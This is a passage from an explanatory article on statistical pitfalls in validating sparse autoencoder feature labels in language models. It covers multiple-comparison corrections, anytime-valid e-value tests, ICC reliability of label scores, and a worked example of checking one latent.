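All of these formulas refer to the population the inputs came from. Asiaee compared a small image classifier with a compressed version while swapping some of their internal values for values from other images. The two networks agreed on about 99% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and on about 69% when the chance was 50%. Both estimates are sound, but the claim that the compressed version behaves like the original is true only for the first population of tests.

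### What breaks the arithmetic

Top examples are the most common violation, since even 300 of them without an exception put no limit on exceptions among weaker firings.

Inputs from the same document are not independent. A contract might contain "the Lessee" in every window, and a latent that fires on one of them will probably fire on the rest. If *n* windows come in groups of *m* per document, and the correlation between results from the same document is ρ, the sample is worth about

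n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent inputs. With ρ = 0.5, 100 windows from ten documents are worth only about 18, and the upper bound after no exceptions rises from 3% to about 15%. Taking one window from each document avoids the problem.

Choosing the best of many features is a third violation. Suppose 1,000 labels are all useless, and a scorer guesses on ten passages for each label. The chance of ten correct guesses for any one label is 1 in 1,024, so there is a 62% chance that at least one label gets a perfect score. Reporting only that label, with the usual interval, would be badly misleading.

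The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of features tested. For 1,000 features, 0.05 becomes 0.00005. This raises the upper bound after 100 inputs with no exceptions from 3% to 9%. Restoring the 3% bound takes about 330 inputs per feature, so testing a thousand times as many features requires only about 3.3 times as many inputs for each.

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not solve every problem with picking the best latent from many. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, searched 24,576 latents for those that were more active when GPT-2 Small made mistakes. The model had to finish sentences such as "After lunch with Anna, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. On 300 prompts, 146 latents passed a strict correction. The latent most strongly associated with failure had a Neuronpedia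 label about cryptographic keys, with an average score of 96 out of 100.

The latent was responding to the phrase "the keys", which appeared in 45 prompts. The model failed on 42 of these and on only 19 of the other 255. Setting the latent to zero did not help. The model answered three of the 45 correctly before the change and two after it. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated five sets of prompts, the model had trouble with "the keys" in all of them, but this latent ranked first in only one.

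Even after the correction, the latent's association with failure was far too strong to be luck. But the correction could not show that the latent caused the failures or that it would stay ranked first. The top ten latents had very similar effect sizes, from 2.66 to 2.93 standard deviations, so small changes in the prompts could reorder them. The high label score did not help establish either point, because the latent also fires on keys unrelated to cryptography.

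*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual ways of validating features, including label scores and interventions, do not control the share of false discoveries when researchers test thousands of them.

Testing the chosen features on new data removes the advantage they gained from luck. Guo and colleagues selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on another 1,755. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) also separates selection from testing, but the twelve latents that first seemed most selective had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for a useful intervention. Features that look perfect in a small sample are often rare, so testing them can require a larger corpus.

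The last violation is to stop adding inputs when the result looks good. Suppose a researcher tests for a difference after each of five equal batches of inputs, at the usual 5% level, and stops at the first positive result. If there is no real difference, the chance of a false positive is about 14%, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

### Tests that allow early stopping

Researchers often want to stop testing early because interventions on large models take a lot of compute. Anytime-valid tests allow this. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, calls these tests the period's most technically novel development. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains the method as a series of bets against the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect.

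A version for features could work with pairs of interventions. On each prompt, the researcher removes the latent under test, then separately removes a control latent. D is +1 if removing the tested latent does more damage and −1 if removing the control does. The researcher starts with $1 and stakes a fraction λ of the current total on +1 each time, so the total after *n* pairs is

W = (1 + λD₁) × (1 + λD₂) × … × (1 + λDₙ)

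If the two latents matter equally, the bets are fair and the expected total stays at $1, so the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher checks. If it does reach $20, the researcher can reject the hypothesis that the latents matter equally at the 5% level.

With λ = ½, a win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Eight wins in a row give $25.63, which is enough, but nine wins and a loss give $19.22, which falls short. A test that fixed its sample size beforehand would need only five wins out of five, so being free to stop at any time requires more trials.

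When researchers test many features, they can apply a procedure called e-BH to these totals, which are known as e-values. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted features that were accepted wrongly. To keep this rate at or below α, e-BH accepts *k* of the *K* features only if each of the *k* has an e-value of at least K/(kα). *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds whenever researchers stop testing, because each e-value is valid at any stopping time.

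*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) applied this combination to SAE latents, using paired removals to test whether the model needed each one. On the same kind of name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, six of 89 candidates passed at a false discovery rate of 5%. By the formula, each of the six needed an e-value of at least 297, which would take 15 straight wins in the betting example. An alternative method, Model-X knockoffs, accepted none of the candidates.

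Five of the six latents already had published descriptions that fit the task, which is encouraging, though such descriptions are uncertain. The other 83 candidates may have real effects that were too small to detect. Khera's procedure produced no false discoveries in ten runs on an artificial task with known answers, and it found latents with large effects more often than those with small ones.

Early stopping can save a lot of computation. Asiaee tested whether a group of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small restored at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour on this task. A betting method needed 102 runs to confirm that it did, while a simpler anytime-valid method needed 1,875. Asiaee acknowledges that neither method can establish whether the score measures the right thing.

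### Would another draw give the same score?

Label scores usually come from one draw of examples. Van der Ben and colleagues tested how far they depend on that draw and on other choices that should not matter much. They used four metrics (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity) and two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied one choice at a time:

- **Corpus:** four collections of text.
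- **Draw:** five random selections of ten examples from each feature's top 100.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original label and three rewordings.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Variance between features comes from stable differences, with some features scoring higher than others every time. Variance within features comes from the same feature scoring differently under different conditions. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. They call anything below 0.5 poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when there are no stable differences at all. In this table, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

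| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference to simulation and detection scores. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even for labels with the same meaning. Simulation and purity had no measurable reliability across draws, so a feature's score on one draw did not help predict its score on the next.

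One Pythia latent received the label "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" on three of the five draws. Its simulation scores on those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Since the label was the same each time, the difference must come from the scoring. Checking that an explainer keeps producing similar labels is therefore no substitute for repeating the scoring.

Lists of the best features were no more stable. On Pythia, the top ten features by simulation, detection or purity score on one draw shared, on average, about one feature or fewer with the top ten on another draw, which is close to what random lists would give. Fuzzing did a little better, with two or three in common. Even a good ICC does not guarantee a stable list. Detection had an ICC of 0.75 across the two explainers on Pythia, but the explainers' top tens shared only one feature.

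The choice of examples alone may not have caused all this. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another, but redrawing each feature's examples at random should barely change an average over more than 200 features. The five draws also ranked in the same order by average score for both models. Something common to every feature in a draw, perhaps the arrangement of the test passages, probably affected the scores. If so, the near-zero values overstate how much the examples matter. The published simulation prompt also specifies one number per text, although the metric is supposed to work token by token.

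Detection has a simpler problem. Each test used 20 passages, so scores could change only in steps of 0.05, and the standard deviation across features was also about 0.05. The test was too small to tell most of the features apart. More passages would help, as would averaging over several draws. The reliability of an average over *k* independent draws is

k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

For detection on Pythia, five draws would raise the ICC from 0.18 to about 0.52, and 14 would raise it to 0.75. If a metric's ICC is zero, adding draws does not raise it.

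Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs. Across the four metrics on Pythia, the design accounted for at most 2% of the variance they traced to the five sources, while the corpus and the draw together accounted for 59% to 88%. On Apertus, the design's share reached 15% for detection. A small difference in scores between two SAEs in different papers could therefore easily come from the test text.

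One proposed stability check for anyone who reports such scores is to repeat the evaluation several times, changing only one choice, preferably the draw. The ICC should be at least 0.5, and the overlap between the top lists should be at least twice what chance would give. Under the proposal, researchers would also report the corpus, how they selected examples, the number of draws, the explainer's version and at least one measure of stability.

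A score that passes the check is repeatable but may still be wrong. The study was also limited to one scorer, one layer of each model, and between 100 and 267 features per condition. It drew only from top examples, so it did not test random or stratified samples of firings. Its figures are better read as a warning about small tests like these than as fixed properties of the four metrics.

### Checking one feature

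Here is one way to check a single label, using the earlier invented latent that fires on months in dates. All intervals are at the 95% level.

1. **State the claim and the population.** The population is English web text from a named corpus, and the latent counts as firing when its activation is above 1. The label should have a precision and a recall of at least 80%. Write this down before looking at any results, and divide the documents into three parts.

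2. **Write the label on the first part.** Give the explainer 60 random firings, each from a different document, so that it has a 95% chance of receiving any meaning that accounts for 5% of firings. It writes "names of months".

3. **Test the label on the second part.** Out of 200 random month names, the latent fires on 118, or 59%. The interval is 52% to 66%, so the label fails. Most of the misses are months without a day number before them, such as "most of April", and the revised label is "names of months after a day number".

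4. **Test the revised label on the third part.** The second part suggested the revision, so it can't also confirm it. Use random matching inputs for precision, and 50 firings from each quarter of the activation range for recall. Add near misses, as Ma and colleagues did to expose broad labels. In this case they are months without a day number.

| Test on the third part | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
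| Matching inputs on which the latent fires | 190 of 200 | 91% to 97% |
| Firings that match the label | 184 of 200 | 87% to 95% |
| Firings in the weakest quarter that match | 37 of 50 | 60% to 84% |
| Near misses on which the latent fires | 0 of 100 | At most 3% |

The label passes overall but is less accurate for weak firings, many of which are on phrases such as "14 days". These tests use existing inputs. The tester could also look for misses nobody thought of by generating new text that resembles the activating examples, as Tian and colleagues did.

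5. **Repeat with other draws and corpora.** Four more draws of 60 firings produce three labels that mention day numbers and one that reads "dates", so the explainer's result is fairly stable. In a collection of novels, the latent fires on 171 of 200 matching inputs, an interval of 80% to 90%. That is lower than for web text, so the two results should stay separate.

6. **Intervene.** Suppose somebody also claims that the latent helps the model to predict a year after "14 March". On 100 new prompts, remove the latent and, separately, a control that fires about as often. Removing the latent lowers the probability of a year by more on 70 of them. The interval, 60% to 78%, is entirely above the 50% that two equally important latents would give.

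7. **Report the intervals along with the population.** Include the first label and its failure, since a reader who sees only the final test cannot tell how many labels came before it.

The third part of the corpus must be large enough to contain 200 firings in separate documents. That requires at least 520,000 tokens for a latent that fires on one token in 2,600, and at least 10 million for one that fires 200 times in 10 million tokens.

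A claim about the subject model, rather than one SAE, also requires checking whether the latent reappears in other SAEs, because training the SAE again can produce different latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but many reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

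The zero-exception formula also applies here. A latent that reappears in all of five new SAEs could still have a true reappearance rate as low as 55%, while one that reappears in all 95 has a rate of at least 97%. Few researchers can train 95 extra SAEs for one label. Without them, the date latent's results support a claim only about this SAE, on English web text and at activations above 1. Under those conditions, it fires on 91% to 97% of month names that follow a day number, and such names make up 87% to 95% of its firings.
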